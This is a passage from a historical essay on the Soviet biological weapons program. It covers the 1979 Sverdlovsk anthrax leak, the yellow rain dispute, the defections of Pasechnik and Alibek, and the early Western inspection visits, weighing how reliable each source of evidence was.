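News of the Sverdlovsk accident reached the West through Soviet émigrés. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, traces the first report to October 1979, when a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt briefly mentioned a germ accident somewhere in Russia. That month the CIA also had an émigré's account of 40 to 60 deaths at a biological warfare institute in Sverdlovsk, but judged the evidence insufficient. In January 1980 the Frankfurt magazine *Possev* correctly named the city and month, and reported an explosion and about a thousand deaths.

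American analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted communications from the spring of 1979. They found roadblocks and what looked like decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and signs that the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, had visited the city. The United States had held part of the evidence for months without recognising it, because a roadblock in a Soviet city meant little without reports of deaths nearby. Analysts had suspected the site for much longer. In the Statecraft interview *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson says that German wartime intelligence had listed a military microbiology laboratory in Sverdlovsk, and that he believes the CIA showed him a satellite photograph of it in 1963.

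In mid-March 1980 the American embassy asked the Soviet Foreign Ministry what had happened. Within days the ministry replied that people had eaten meat from diseased animals. By then White House leaks had made the accusation public, and some observers thought this had ruined any chance of settling the matter quietly. The Soviet news agency Tass accused Washington of trying to spur the arms race.

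In a memorandum from about this time, the CIA called the evidence for a weapons accident circumstantial but compelling. One main point was that the Soviet authorities had used military forces almost exclusively to handle the outbreak. The CIA was right about the leak but probably wrong about the military's role. Meselson's team later interviewed people in the city and found that soldiers had played little or no part in the medical response. Reports of an explosion were probably wrong too, since people from the weapons program later blamed a filter that maintenance staff had failed to replace.

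### Why the CIA's own consultant had doubts

Meselson had campaigned against biological weapons since the 1960s, and early in 1980 the CIA asked him to help assess the evidence. His main difficulty was that new cases had kept appearing for about six weeks. A cloud of spores passes quickly, and according to the textbooks, people who inhale anthrax fall ill within days, so a single leak should have caused a short burst of cases. Infected meat sitting in refrigerators across the city could explain a long outbreak much better.

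In *Corrections and comments on text from Bill Broad*, his notes to a journalist writing a book on germ warfare, Meselson (2001) recalls how the CIA's working group tried to solve this. Some members suggested that spores had settled on the ground and been blown back into the air. Meselson argued that too few would rise in a form people could inhale, and the group eventually agreed. It then settled on the explanation that the cloud had killed the first victims and infected cattle, whose meat killed the later ones.

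This theory required a good number of intestinal cases, but none of the CIA's informants had reported any. Meselson concluded that the informants might be unable to tell intestinal anthrax from inhaled anthrax, which would make their reports of inhaled anthrax unreliable too. One informant, a doctor who had emigrated to Israel, had been in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak but had not treated any of the patients.

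Meselson also learned that an American physicist, Donald Ellis, worked in the city from mid-April to mid-May 1979 and noticed nothing unusual. This was weak evidence against a leak, because Ellis arrived about two weeks after the release and there were fewer than a hundred known victims in a very large city.

Even so, Meselson was not convinced by the Soviet account in 1980. In April, he told a congressional hearing that he, too, could not understand the account if many of the victims really had a respiratory disease. He had also found one of the best clues when he mapped villages where, according to a Soviet veterinary journal, livestock had caught anthrax. Four of them lay in a straight line, which he thought might be because a highway ran that way.

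The textbook incubation period for inhaled anthrax was wrong, and it rested on very few human cases. Experiments on monkeys in the 1950s and 1960s had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for weeks and that illness may begin as late as about 90 days after exposure. These findings answered Meselson's objection and were already in print in 1980, but neither he nor the anthrax specialists in the working group used them.

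### The Soviet doctors present their case

Meselson kept asking to visit Sverdlovsk. A trip looked possible in 1983, until a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and his contact wrote that the time was no longer right. In August 1986 the Soviet health ministry invited him to Moscow instead and paid for the trip. U.S. Embassy Moscow's *Visit to Moscow of Professor Matthew Meselson* (1986), a secret cable to Washington, noted that the invitation came three days after an American protest about treaty violations. A conference to review the BWC was also due to open in Geneva on 8 September, and a Soviet official briefed delegates there on the outbreak.

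In April 1988 three Soviet doctors presented the Soviet account of the outbreak to more than 200 scientists and arms-control specialists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, 1988) describes it in detail. According to the account, a plant in the nearby town of Aramil had made 29 tons of bone meal for animal feed without sterilising it properly. Private owners fed it to their livestock, then illegally sold meat from the sick animals. The doctors reported 79 intestinal cases, 64 of them fatal, and 17 skin infections, none of them fatal.

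They also had explanations for the awkward details. They said many victims worked at one ceramics factory because it had sold its staff meat from an infected carcass. Only one child fell ill, they said, because families saved scarce meat for the adult who did the heaviest work and schools served inspected meat. They also showed autopsy photographs of damaged intestines. The photographs may well have been genuine, since anthrax toxin spreads through the whole body however the infection starts.

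The geneticist Joshua Lederberg heard the same account in Moscow in October 1986. In a memo, *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979 and Soviet Compliance* (1986), he judged it "very likely to be true" and dismissed most of the émigré testimony as hearsay. He was wrong about the epidemic, but he sensibly added that the United States had reason to worry about secret military work on germs even if the deaths were natural. He advised it to press that issue and stop treating the outbreak as important evidence.

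Meselson called the Soviet account plausible and consistent with what was known about anthrax. In his 2001 notes he insists he never said it was correct and always held that only an independent visit could settle the matter. The record of his requests supports the second point. But in his 1988 article he leaned towards the Soviet side, writing that more documents from Moscow could remove "any remaining reasonable doubt that the outbreak was a natural occurrence". The CIA drew the opposite conclusion from the doctors' tour and in May 1988 called their account a fabrication.

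### Where the victims were on 2 April

The political obstacle disappeared when the Soviet Union collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, now Russia's president, had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. He told President Bush in February 1992 that an accident at a military site had caused the outbreak, and in May he told a newspaper that the KGB had admitted this. He gave no supporting details. Meselson's team visited in June 1992 and again in August 1993.

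Local pathologists still had notes on 42 autopsies and preserved tissue from the victims. The slides showed damage between the lungs that is characteristic of inhaled anthrax. This disposed of the claim that everyone had died from eating meat, but did not show where the spores had come from. To find the source, the team worked out where the victims had been and compared the pattern with the wind:

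1. It started from a list of 68 people who had died, compiled from KGB records so that the government could compensate their families. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist married to Meselson, directed interviews with relatives and survivors to learn where each patient had worked and lived.
2. It marked each patient's probable daytime location in the week of 2 April on a satellite photograph. Most workers went on the map at their workplaces, and pensioners, night workers and people on holiday at their homes.
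3. It looked for patients whose movements could fix the date. Five men lived and worked elsewhere but had attended army reserve classes at Compound 32, next to Compound 19. The classes began on the morning of 2 April.
4. It obtained the wind readings that the city's airport had recorded every three hours.

The team knew where 66 patients, including some survivors, had lived and worked. Of these, 60 had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Three of the other six had jobs, such as driving a truck, that could have taken them into the strip. Six villages with sick animals lay along the same line, the farthest 50 kilometres away. Between the start of the reserve classes and the first illness, the wind blew along this line only on 2 April. During the rest of the month, fewer than 2% of readings showed the wind blowing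 that way.

Meselson and colleagues concluded that an airborne release from Compound 19 on that day caused the outbreak. They removed three people from the official list of deaths because their tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man, for a total of 66. They also identified 11 survivors. They could not explain why no inhalation victim was younger than 24.

The case is strong because the evidence came from independent sources. The KGB's list, widows' memories, the airport's weather log and village vets' reports all pointed to the same place, and the last three to the same few days. Olga Yampolskaya, one of the Soviet doctors who had briefed Meselson in 1986, co-wrote the paper. The Russian military did not accept its findings. In 1998 General Valentin Yevstigneyev still maintained that nobody on the base had fallen ill, although the official list of the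 dead includes five residents of Compound 19.

### How much anthrax escaped?

The BWC permits defensive research, so the leak that Meselson's team had proved did not necessarily mean the Soviet Union had violated the treaty. The next dispute was about the size of the leak.

About 2% of the workers in one large building at the ceramics factory had died, and the team calculated how many spores must have left Compound 19 to kill that share of people at that distance. The result depends on the lethal dose, which nobody knows exactly. Two sets of assumptions based on monkey experiments gave totals that differed by a factor of 150, so the team put the release at between a few milligrams and nearly a gram. The US Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated as much as ten kilograms. William Patrick, a veteran of the old American weapons program, said that he and other experts "hooted" when they heard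 Meselson's figure.

A leak of one gram might have come from permitted research, though a leak of kilograms almost certainly could not. But a gram could also escape from a factory that made tons, so even an exact figure for the leak would not have shown what the site was for. When the paper appeared, an American diplomatic official said that the formal treaty violation was still an open issue, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. The best evidence that Compound 19 was a weapons plant is testimony, above all Alibek's account of large-scale production there. The Soviet government's behaviour is also some evidence. Wade (1994), in *Method & Madness; Armed With Integrity*, asked why Moscow would have gone to such lengths to lie about a mere research accident.

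*A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) describes DNA sequenced from the preserved tissue of two victims. Only about 1.2% of the DNA came from the anthrax bacterium, but that was enough to cover 99% of a reference genome. The strain closely resembled natural ones and was related to a Russian vaccine strain. The researchers found no sign of genetic engineering or of selection for drug resistance, and inferred that the weapons program had taken a suitable strain from nature and altered it as little as possible.

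That inference assumes the weapons program existed. Infected sheep would also carry a natural strain, so the genome alone could not have shown whether the outbreak came from a leak or from bad meat. The study also did not settle Yevstigneyev's 1998 argument that one accident could not explain the several strains other researchers had reported. Sahl and colleagues saw no mixture of strains in their two samples, but the other victims' tissue held too little DNA to test this way.

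### Yellow rain

During the Sverdlovsk dispute, the United States made a second accusation, which has held up far worse. Refugees and soldiers from Laos and Cambodia had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that made people ill. In February 1982 an American intelligence estimate concluded that the Soviet Union had developed weapons from mycotoxins (poisons made by moulds) and supplied them to Lao and Vietnamese forces. It put the deaths in the thousands.

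The physical evidence came mainly from one private laboratory, which reported mycotoxins in samples from the region. According to Meselson, the US Army's laboratory tested more than 200 samples and the British laboratory at Porton Down tested about 50, and neither found mycotoxins. Both used methods designed to avoid false positives. He also cites an American intelligence document which states that the private laboratory had reported toxin in control samples, where there should have been none.

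Thomas Seeley, a bee specialist at Yale, proposed that the yellow spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, and an analysis of the pollen in them supported him. In Thailand, Seeley, Meselson and a Thai colleague found that showers of bee droppings were common and that local people seldom knew what they were.

Meselson led the bee research, so he is a party to the dispute. But Wampler and Blanton also call the charge unsubstantiated, and Wade wrote that the truth was too humiliating for Washington ever to acknowledge. The research removes most of the physical evidence for the American charge, though it does not prove that nobody in Laos was ever attacked with a poison.

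The two accusations had become linked. A State Department legal memorandum from about 1982 considered them together as grounds for formally charging the Soviet Union, and both rested on the word of the same intelligence agencies, which kept most of their evidence secret. When the case for one failed, people had reason to distrust the other. In 1988 a Federation of American Scientists editorial, published beside Meselson's article, dismissed both as "largely discredited". The yellow rain charge probably made a true accusation easier to reject, though it is hard to say how many minds it changed.

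### Why suspicion did not lead to action

Almost every sign from Sverdlovsk had an innocent reading that a reasonable person could hold at the time:

| Sign | Suspicious reading | Innocent reading | What later evidence showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadblocks | The army was sealing off a contaminated area | Police were stopping uninspected meat | Checkpoints did confiscate meat, but meat was not the cause |
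| Six weeks of new cases | A leak, then infected cattle | Families eating stored meat | One leak, with a long delay before some people fell ill |
| Sick livestock in a line of villages | A cloud moving downwind | A highway along the same route | The line matched the wind on 2 April |
| Many victims at one factory | The factory lay close to the military site | The factory had sold infected meat | The factory lay in the path of the cloud |
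| A closed military microbiology site | A weapons plant | Permitted research on defence | Former insiders described weapons production |

The signs were more persuasive together than separately, but scientists and intelligence analysts weighed them differently. Analysts have to give a government the most likely explanation from incomplete reports. Meselson wanted each step in the argument to hold up on its own, and several did not. His objections were mostly reasonable, but they led him towards the wrong conclusion. The analysts reached the right one, although some of their evidence was bad.

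Better evidence would have required a visit, and the BWC gave nobody the right to demand one. The Soviet Union treated the outbreak as an internal public health matter that fell outside its duty to consult other parties. In the spring of 1980 American diplomats heard that Moscow might ask the World Health Organization to investigate, but the State Department suspected that the Soviet Union would control the inquiry and keep foreign specialists out of the city. In 1987 the Soviet Union listed the military site in Sverdlovsk in its report to the other parties, but said the site held no pathogens. Meselson recalls that a Soviet diplomat had to ask him for the site's coordinates because the Ministry of Defence would not give them to the Foreign Ministry.

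Western intelligence on the wider program was also patchy. Satellite photographs showed what looked like a test grid on the island in the Aral Sea, and the press had named suspect sites in several cities even before 1979. But in 1981 an American interagency group concluded only that there was a "high probability" that the Soviet Union still had some anthrax for use in war, and that an active program at Sverdlovsk was "possible". By 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency was saying publicly that the Soviet effort was far too large for any peaceful purpose. Wampler and Blanton judge that such claims understated the program, though many scientists thought them exaggerated at the time.

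The United States repeated its accusations through the 1980s but never took a formal complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. It also did not let the issue hold up other agreements. In December 1987 President Reagan reported to Congress that the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk did not fit American information. That same month he and Gorbachev signed a treaty that required both countries to scrap their intermediate-range missiles and gave inspectors the right to visit missile sites in each.

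## What did Pasechnik and Alibek reveal, and how reliable were they?

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected during a business trip to France. According to an obituary titled *Vladimir Pasechnik*, he slipped away from his KGB minder and went to the British embassy in Paris. He was the first person to defect from Biopreparat. Three years later its second-in-command, Kanatjan Alibekov, left for the United States, where he took the name Ken Alibek. Much of what outsiders know about the Soviet program comes from these two men. Neither saw the whole program, and some of what Alibek later said is probably wrong.

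### The view from Leningrad

Pasechnik gave his first interview in January 1993, to a British journalist. Urban (1993), in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret*, says Pasechnik got his own institute in 1975, at 38, and spent five years fighting for staff, equipment and buildings before its real work began. (Urban says he defected on a trip to Britain, but the other accounts say France.) Pasechnik said that nobody told him directly what the institute was for, and that he worked it out from top-secret papers sent to him.

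The institute studied how to make disease agents more effective as weapons. It used only vaccine strains because it was in the middle of a city. Obolensk handled the dangerous plague and anthrax bacteria, and Koltsovo handled the viruses. Pasechnik knew the research well from his work there. He also knew what Biopreparat's council discussed, including the idea that special forces could release plague in an undeclared war and the government could deny it.

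Pasechnik had never worked on production, however. Alibek and Handelman write that this reassured Biopreparat's managers, since most of what he could say about weapons production would be hearsay. But the managers also realised that he would reveal the main secret, Biopreparat's purpose.

### What the British learned from him

In the obituary *Vladimir Pasechnik*, Wright (2001) credits him with first alerting Western intelligence to the extent of the secret research. British analysts had already suspected a good deal. Christopher Davis, who served on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff and helped debrief Pasechnik, says in Frontline's television interview *Dr. Christopher Davis* that they already had "quite a lot of the bones" and a little of the flesh, but not the details about weapons.

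The analysts had not settled whether the program was tactical or strategic. A tactical weapon helps win a battle, while a strategic one can decide a whole war, usually by striking the enemy's homeland. Shortly after Pasechnik arrived, Davis was dismayed to read in a message that a large part of the program was strategic. Plague and smallpox suit strategic attacks on large civilian populations because they spread from person to person. Pasechnik told Urban that he had doubted the value of germ-filled shells in battle, because the fighting could be over before the soldiers fell ill.

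According to CISSM, a comment he made in his debriefing also led the Americans to rediscover their own disinformation campaign, which had told Soviet intelligence that the United States had a secret program after 1969. The CIA then studied what the Soviets had believed in those years.

At first the British could check Pasechnik's story only against the intelligence they already had. That was a weak test, because analysts easily believe a witness who confirms what they have long suspected. Specialists from different fields also questioned him for several months, which was probably a better test, since a false account is hard to keep consistent in that much detail. The Americans also joined in early. By April 1990 President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher were confident enough to authorise a formal protest.

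Stronger confirmation came later, in January 1991, when British and American visitors saw test chambers at Obolensk and Koltsovo, and in April 1992, when President Yeltsin admitted the program and banned it. Russia then declared to the United Nations that offensive research had taken place in Leningrad, Obolensk and Koltsovo. Even so, Pasechnik's successor told Urban that December that the institute had never had any direct contact with making biological weapons, though another scientist there whispered to Urban not to believe him.

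### How Moscow responded

Alibek had personally approved Pasechnik's trip, so he was in trouble at once. He recalls that a damage-control group met within weeks and agreed to destroy everything related to secret work at the Leningrad institute. One official proposed killing Pasechnik, and a KGB colonel quietly ended the discussion.

KGB chairman Vladimir Kryuchkov reportedly advised Gorbachev to scrap the production lines because the secret was out. Alibek, who did not yet want to disarm, supported the idea because he reasoned that Biopreparat could keep its research and stored strains, and would then never be more than three or four months from full capacity.

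All this comes from Alibek. For the government's side, there are the papers of Vitaly Katayev, the Central Committee official who had helped to rebuke the Foreign Ministry in January 1990. *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* (Porfirenko, 2007) lists them. Katayev, a missile engineer, joined the Central Committee's staff in 1974 and moved to Gorbachev's in 1990. The Hoover Institution at Stanford acquired the papers in 2002, the year after he died. They are valuable because Soviet officials wrote them for one another, not for a foreign audience. But they include only what Katayev kept, and officials also lied to one another.

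The papers that Hoffman published show that the Soviet government chose concealment before any protest arrived. A note of 19 December 1989 reports a high-level decision to keep blaming natural causes for the Sverdlovsk outbreak, though it also contains a hint that the military compound might have been involved. In a memo three weeks later, Yazov, the defence minister, blocked the Foreign Ministry's proposal to tell the West slightly more and assured his colleagues that there had been no accident at the compound.

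The American and British ambassadors, Jack Matlock and Sir Rodric Braithwaite, delivered their protest on 14 May 1990. (Davis recalls that the two leaders authorised it by April, which also supports this date over the March one in Leitenberg's testimony.) They told Alexander Bessmertnykh, the first deputy foreign minister, that they had information about a large, secret Soviet program, and he took detailed notes.

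Zaikov sent his letter about the program to Gorbachev and Shevardnadze the next day. It was selective, but it did not deny that the program existed. According to a line CISSM quotes from it, the Ministry of Defence had "12 recipes and means for using them" by 1985.

Two days later, on a private drive outside Moscow, the American secretary of state, James Baker, handed Shevardnadze a short paper on what the United States knew. Baker recalled him saying that "he didn't think it could be so, but he would check it out." Shevardnadze may not have read Zaikov's letter by then. He had no such excuse on 1 August, when he told Baker that there were no biological weapons. Officials had met twice in Zaikov's office in the last days of July to write Shevardnadze's talking points.

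Western leaders kept the dispute private. Bush did not raise the program with Gorbachev at the Malta summit in December 1989. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which senior American and British figures pressed Gorbachev or Shevardnadze to close it. A former Bush administration official later told Alibek that they did so quietly because they feared a public quarrel would endanger other arms agreements and weaken Gorbachev, and because they believed private pressure would work. That pressure led to the first visits, but handling the matter privately also gave the program time. Alibek says that Biopreparat went on developing new weapons for two more years.

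### What Gorbachev knew, and when

Zaikov's letter establishes that Gorbachev knew about the Soviet biological weapons program from 15 May 1990 onwards, and he discussed the subject privately with Bush at Camp David on 2 June. According to CISSM, he first told Western leaders that he did not know but would find out. Later he said that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons, but that he had heard the Americans did. By April 1991 he also had a letter from the new British prime minister, John Major, with an addition on the Soviet program.

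How much Gorbachev knew before May 1990, beyond what the Politburo had discussed since 1986, is harder to say. Alibek tells three stories about it:

- In 1988 Gorbachev signed a decree ordering mobile production equipment, so that the assembly lines could stay a step ahead of inspectors.
- Within about a week of hearing about Pasechnik's defection in October 1989, he ordered whatever measures were needed to protect Biopreparat from further damage.
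- On 5 May 1990 Alibek's chief, General Yury Kalinin, showed him a decree from Gorbachev that ended Biopreparat's offensive work.

Alibek did not deal with Gorbachev directly in any of these episodes. He heard about the 1989 order, for instance, from Kalinin. The decree of May 1990 looks like the best evidence, because Alibek had helped to draft it and read the final version. But it came back with an extra paragraph telling Biopreparat to keep all its facilities ready for further manufacture, which cancelled most of the rest of the decree. Alibek suspected a colleague of adding the paragraph, and it's unclear whether Gorbachev read the decree closely or at all. For weeks beforehand, Gorbachev's assistant had been telling Kalinin that Gorbachev was too swamped with papers to see it.

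Alibek and Handelman name the same four fully informed leaders as the CISSM slides, including Gorbachev. This may not be independent confirmation, because the slides draw on Alibek elsewhere and their list may have come from him.

Gorbachev probably knew about the program well before the protest, despite his denials, but he may not have been able to stop it easily. Leitenberg points out that in 1990 and 1991 Gorbachev was also dealing with German reunification, food shortages, republics that wanted independence, and Yeltsin's bid for power. By then he was relying on the hardliners for support. These pressures may explain why he failed to close the program.

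### The man who prepared the lies

Alibek saw much more than Pasechnik had. He was a Kazakh who had trained as an army doctor, and he joined Biopreparat in 1975. He worked at Omutninsk, ran the Stepnogorsk plant and moved to Moscow in 1987. In 1988 he became first deputy chief of Biopreparat. He read the five-year plan, which listed nearly 300 projects, and went over the budget with the state planners. He also knew from his own work how the factories would switch to wartime production.

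From 1988 Alibek was also in charge of preparing for inspectors, so he could tell the West how the deception worked. Biopreparat made its staff memorise a manual of answers to every question a visitor might ask. A task force with the equivalent of $400,000 drew up plans for a fictitious defence plant to explain why supposedly civilian laboratories needed such strict containment. Alibek rejected a colonel's report warning that only the most gullible visitor would believe the giant fermenters were for pesticides.

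Alibek then helped choose which sites to show the American and British visitors in January 1991, and hosted them. The plan was to waste their time with a slow bus, long speeches and plenty of alcohol. At Obolensk, the director warned them that they might have to spend weeks in quarantine if they entered certain laboratories. Alibek had already had the place disinfected, so they could have walked through without protective clothing.

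By his own account, Alibek changed his mind about the Soviet program gradually. In 1990 he asked Soviet intelligence for evidence of an American program, and the officers could name only old sites he already knew about. In December 1991 he toured American facilities and found no evidence of a program. Kalinin attached a summary to the delegation's report claiming that the visit had proved one existed, and Alibek resigned.

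Alibek went into business, but his phones clicked and a policeman began to note when he came and went. In June 1992 he went to Kazakhstan, hoping for a job organising the new army's health service. Officials instead offered him command of a "medical-biological directorate", which he took to mean weapons, and he refused. That autumn he left for the United States with his family, helped by a friend who had contacted an American defence official for him.

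For most of the next year, American officials from several agencies questioned him nearly every weekday. His book, *Biohazard*, did not appear until 1999.

### What holds up

Other evidence supports the main parts of Alibek's account: what Biopreparat was for, how it hid its work and how officials lied to foreign governments. His claims about particular weapons are less well supported.

| Claim | Witness | Other evidence | Standing |
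|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat was a cover for weapons work | Both | Yeltsin's admission and Russia's declaration to the UN | Confirmed |
| Senior officials organised the denials | Alibek | Katayev's papers | Confirmed, though some of Alibek's dates look wrong |
| Obolensk had chambers for explosive tests | Alibek | The visitors of 1991 saw a chamber with dented steel walls | Confirmed |
| Scientists were developing plague that resists antibiotics | Pasechnik, who said it was unfinished in 1989 | CISSM says genetically altered agents were ready by 1990 | Work confirmed, progress uncertain |
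| The military planned to put germs on SS-18 missiles | Alibek | CISSM reports a project that stalled | No sign of a finished weapon |
| Scientists tried to combine smallpox with another virus | Alibek | CISSM lists a project on hybrid viruses | No sign of a finished weapon |

Alibek's dates conflict with those in Katayev's papers. In Alibek's book, the Western protest arrives in late 1989, a reply is ready by February 1990, and the argument that follows leads to the decree of 5 May. In Katayev's papers, the protest arrives on 14 May, nine days after the decree. Alibek was writing years later and seems to have remembered scenes better than their order. He may have confused this protest with one of the many earlier American complaints, or he may have misdated the decree.

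### Germs on intercontinental missiles

Alibek's best-known claim is that Soviet leaders decided to arm SS-18 missiles with disease agents. The SS-18 carried ten warheads and had a range of about 6,000 miles. In the first chapter of his book, Alibek writes that a general called him to army headquarters late in the winter of 1988 and told him that leaders "at the highest levels" had made the decision. By his account, three colonels asked how long the agents would take to prepare, and he estimated ten to fourteen days. In later meetings he heard New York, Los Angeles, Seattle and Chicago named as targets. He also writes that the Soviet Union had adapted single-warhead intercontinental missiles to carry germs by the 1970s.

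If this were true, the program could have struck the American mainland. Leitenberg and Zilinskas reject it. The slides from CISSM give several reasons:

- The claim does not appear in the records of Alibek's debriefings.
- American intelligence does not believe that such a weapon existed.
- The only relevant missile test they know of involved an older model, the SS-11, in the 1970s.
- Work on a version for the SS-18 had also begun in the 1970s, and it stalled. Alibek says nobody had considered the missile for this purpose before 1988.

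Alibek might answer the first point by saying that his debriefers did not ask. He complains in the book that strategic questions did not interest them. But Defense Department officials were among his questioners, and it is hard to believe that they would have passed over germ-armed missiles aimed at American cities if he had mentioned them. The Frontline interview with Davis gives Alibek a little support. When the interviewer assumed that the Soviet Union could put germs on intercontinental missiles, Davis called this "an incredible achievement" and did not object. But he gave no evidence for it, and most of his answer was about how difficult it would be.

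The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Alibek describes a meeting about a plan and does not say he ever saw an armed SS-18, while Leitenberg accepts that somebody had worked on the idea. Alibek may well have attended that meeting and done that calculation, even if the project went no further. The subject was also well outside his own field. He says that Biopreparat paid little attention to how the military would deliver its products, that he had never before met anyone from the colonels' unit, and that he never saw those three colonels again.

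In 1989 Alibek approved money for work on combining viruses, and one aim of the program was to find out whether smallpox and Ebola could be combined in a weapon. He thinks the research continued after he left, because former colleagues published papers during the 1990s on a harmless virus related to smallpox. Peter Jahrling, an American army virologist who attended some of the debriefings, called the combined weapon "sheer fantasy". Alibek admits he has no way of knowing whether anyone made one. He is a good witness to the program's aims in 1989, but his claim about later years rests on published papers.

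### How far to trust an insider

Alibek deserves most trust on production and the deception of visitors, which he ran himself, and Pasechnik on research in Leningrad. One of Alibek's debriefers sensibly ruled out speculation about what could happen, telling him, "We're only interested in what you know," though Alibek found this short-sighted. His warnings that Russia kept much of its program alive in the late 1990s may be right, but by then he had not worked there for years, and he based them on scientific papers, the promotion of certain officers and an anniversary brochure.

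Pasechnik's motives are of limited use in judging his reliability. Urban reports that he acted out of disgust with his work. According to Pasechnik's obituary, he had also tried to move his institute towards medicine, and the authorities took a compound he hoped to test against cancer and used it to make plague more potent. Alibek remembered him at 51 as gloomy about having to retire at 55. All of this could be true, and none of it makes his account of the program false.

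A more useful test is what a witness gains from a particular claim. Pasechnik said he learned only after defecting that the work broke a treaty. That claim deserves some doubt because it lessens his guilt and nobody can check it. Alibek's American contacts had promised him paid work as a consultant on biological defence, which gave him a reason to describe the danger as large and current. But he also admitted to years of expert lying, and those admissions are easier to believe because they did him no credit.

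A second insider's account corroborates the first only if it is independent. Pasechnik's and Alibek's accounts support each other on Yevgeny Vinogradov, a deputy director of the institute in Leningrad. Pasechnik called him the key man in the institute's military research, and Alibek separately describes him giving the 1991 visitors a false explanation for a suspicious machine. In 1992 another person from the institute defected, and his information helped Britain and the United States press Russia into the September agreement on visits.

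The best checks on defectors' accounts come from sources that no defector could have influenced. One such check came at Obolensk, where Davis took out a map and asked to see a large building, which held the site's newest explosive test chamber. Alibek was sure that Pasechnik could not have known about the chamber, and assumed that the map came from satellite photographs. In Iraq, Hussein Kamel's departure later prompted his own government to release documents, while the false stories of another insider, "Curveball", went largely unchecked.

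## What could inspectors establish once they were inside Soviet and Russian sites?

Between January 1991 and January 1994, joint American and British teams visited seven biological institutes and factories in the Soviet Union and Russia, two of them twice. They saw much that their hosts could not explain as peaceful work, but they found no single piece of conclusive proof and never entered a military laboratory. The British microbiologist David Kelly, who took part in every visit, describes them in the *Verification Yearbook 2002*, published by VERTIC, a London research centre on treaty verification. The teams' own reports were still classified when he wrote, so outsiders depend heavily on his account. Kelly worked for one of the accusing governments, but Alibek, who hosted the 1991 visits, also describes the deception from the Soviet side.

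### Months to prepare

Gorbachev issued the invitation in 1990, after the American and British protest that May. Kelly says it came without conditions at first. The two sides then had to agree on the length of each visit, the size of the team, which places it could enter, what it could record and which vaccinations its members needed. Most of these were reasonable things to settle, since inspectors should be vaccinated before entering a plague laboratory, for example. But the Soviet side also learned from the talks where the team was going, and had time to clean the laboratories and prepare cover stories.

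The Western governments could hardly have insisted on a surprise visit, because the BWC gave them no right to enter any site. They chose four institutes that Pasechnik knew well, so that the team could compare what it saw with his detailed account. The visits were therefore a good test of his testimony, but they covered research, which Western intelligence already understood best, and left out the factories and the military laboratories.

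### Four institutes in January 1991

The team had at most fifteen members, including interpreters, and little experience with arms-control inspections. Kelly mentions no particular dispute at the immunology institute in Lyubuchany, near the town of Chekhov. The other three institutes had chambers for testing aerosols, which are clouds of particles fine enough to float and be inhaled. Some of these chambers could withstand explosions, and the hosts did not want anyone to look at them closely.

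At Obolensk, officials refused to let the team into the moving-air test chambers and the plague laboratories, citing quarantine. Kelly calls this reason spurious, and Alibek's account supports him. The officials and the team also clashed over the explosion chamber, the one with dented steel walls. Kelly believes the officials knew that a closer look would expose the weapons work.

At the virus institute Vector in Koltsovo, technical staff admitted that they were researching smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. Vector was not supposed to have the virus, and Biopreparat's planned cover story was evidently not ready, because the officials could not properly explain why Vector had it. They also could not explain why staff were studying orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in an aerosol chamber that could withstand explosions.

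At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts said that the aerosol and explosion chambers were for agricultural projects and that some sealed milling machines were for grinding salt, which doesn't need to be sealed in. They also misrepresented the institute's work on plague, especially its work on how to produce it.

Inspectors could learn more from the hosts' false explanations than from the equipment. Defensive research on biological weapons also uses aerosol chambers, and the Soviet Union had already told other governments that it had a defensive program. If the chambers had been for lawful defensive research, the hosts could have said so.

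The team had little chance to prove its suspicions. Kelly writes that it could not work with documents, that the two sides argued over taking samples, and that conversations were stilted. It also had too little time to investigate the main questions on site.

### A visit for a visit

By late 1990, Soviet negotiators were saying they expected to inspect Western sites in return. According to CISSM, Britain opposed this. Kelly thinks the demand partly served to win over institute directors, who were shocked at having to show secret laboratories to foreigners. It also kept the process going, but it put the accusers under investigation too, and he regards it as the first step in the loss of American and British confidence.

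In October 1991 the Soviet side asked to visit four American sites and none in Britain. Dugway in Utah, Fort Detrick in Maryland and Pine Bluff in Arkansas had contributed to the American weapons program before 1969. The fourth, in Swiftwater, Pennsylvania, belonged to a contractor that supplied vaccines for military use.

The Soviet team visited the United States in December. At Pine Bluff it saw crumbling storage bunkers, old fermenters and derelict lines for filling weapons, and at Fort Detrick it saw partly dismantled aerosol chambers. The Soviet side then claimed that the United States had mothballed its program and could restart it. Kelly calls this an obvious attempt to match the Western charges. Alibek, who was on the trip, found no evidence of a current program.

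A derelict filling line shows only that a country once filled weapons, and the United States had openly admitted doing so. The Soviet Union still denied ever having had a biological weapons program, so similar equipment there was much stronger evidence of deceit. But the test grids at Dugway were in working order. Kelly says they were part of defensive work connected with the Gulf War, and a Soviet inspector would have had to take the Americans' word for that.

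### The statement of September 1992

Many of the people who had run the program kept their posts after President Yeltsin banned it in April 1992. According to CISSM, he promised to dismiss several of them, including Biopreparat's chief, Kalinin, but did not. On 22 August, after the latest defection from the Leningrad institute, the British foreign secretary and the American deputy secretary of state formally complained. The British, American and Russian governments met in Moscow in September and issued a joint statement on the 14th, which began the trilateral process.

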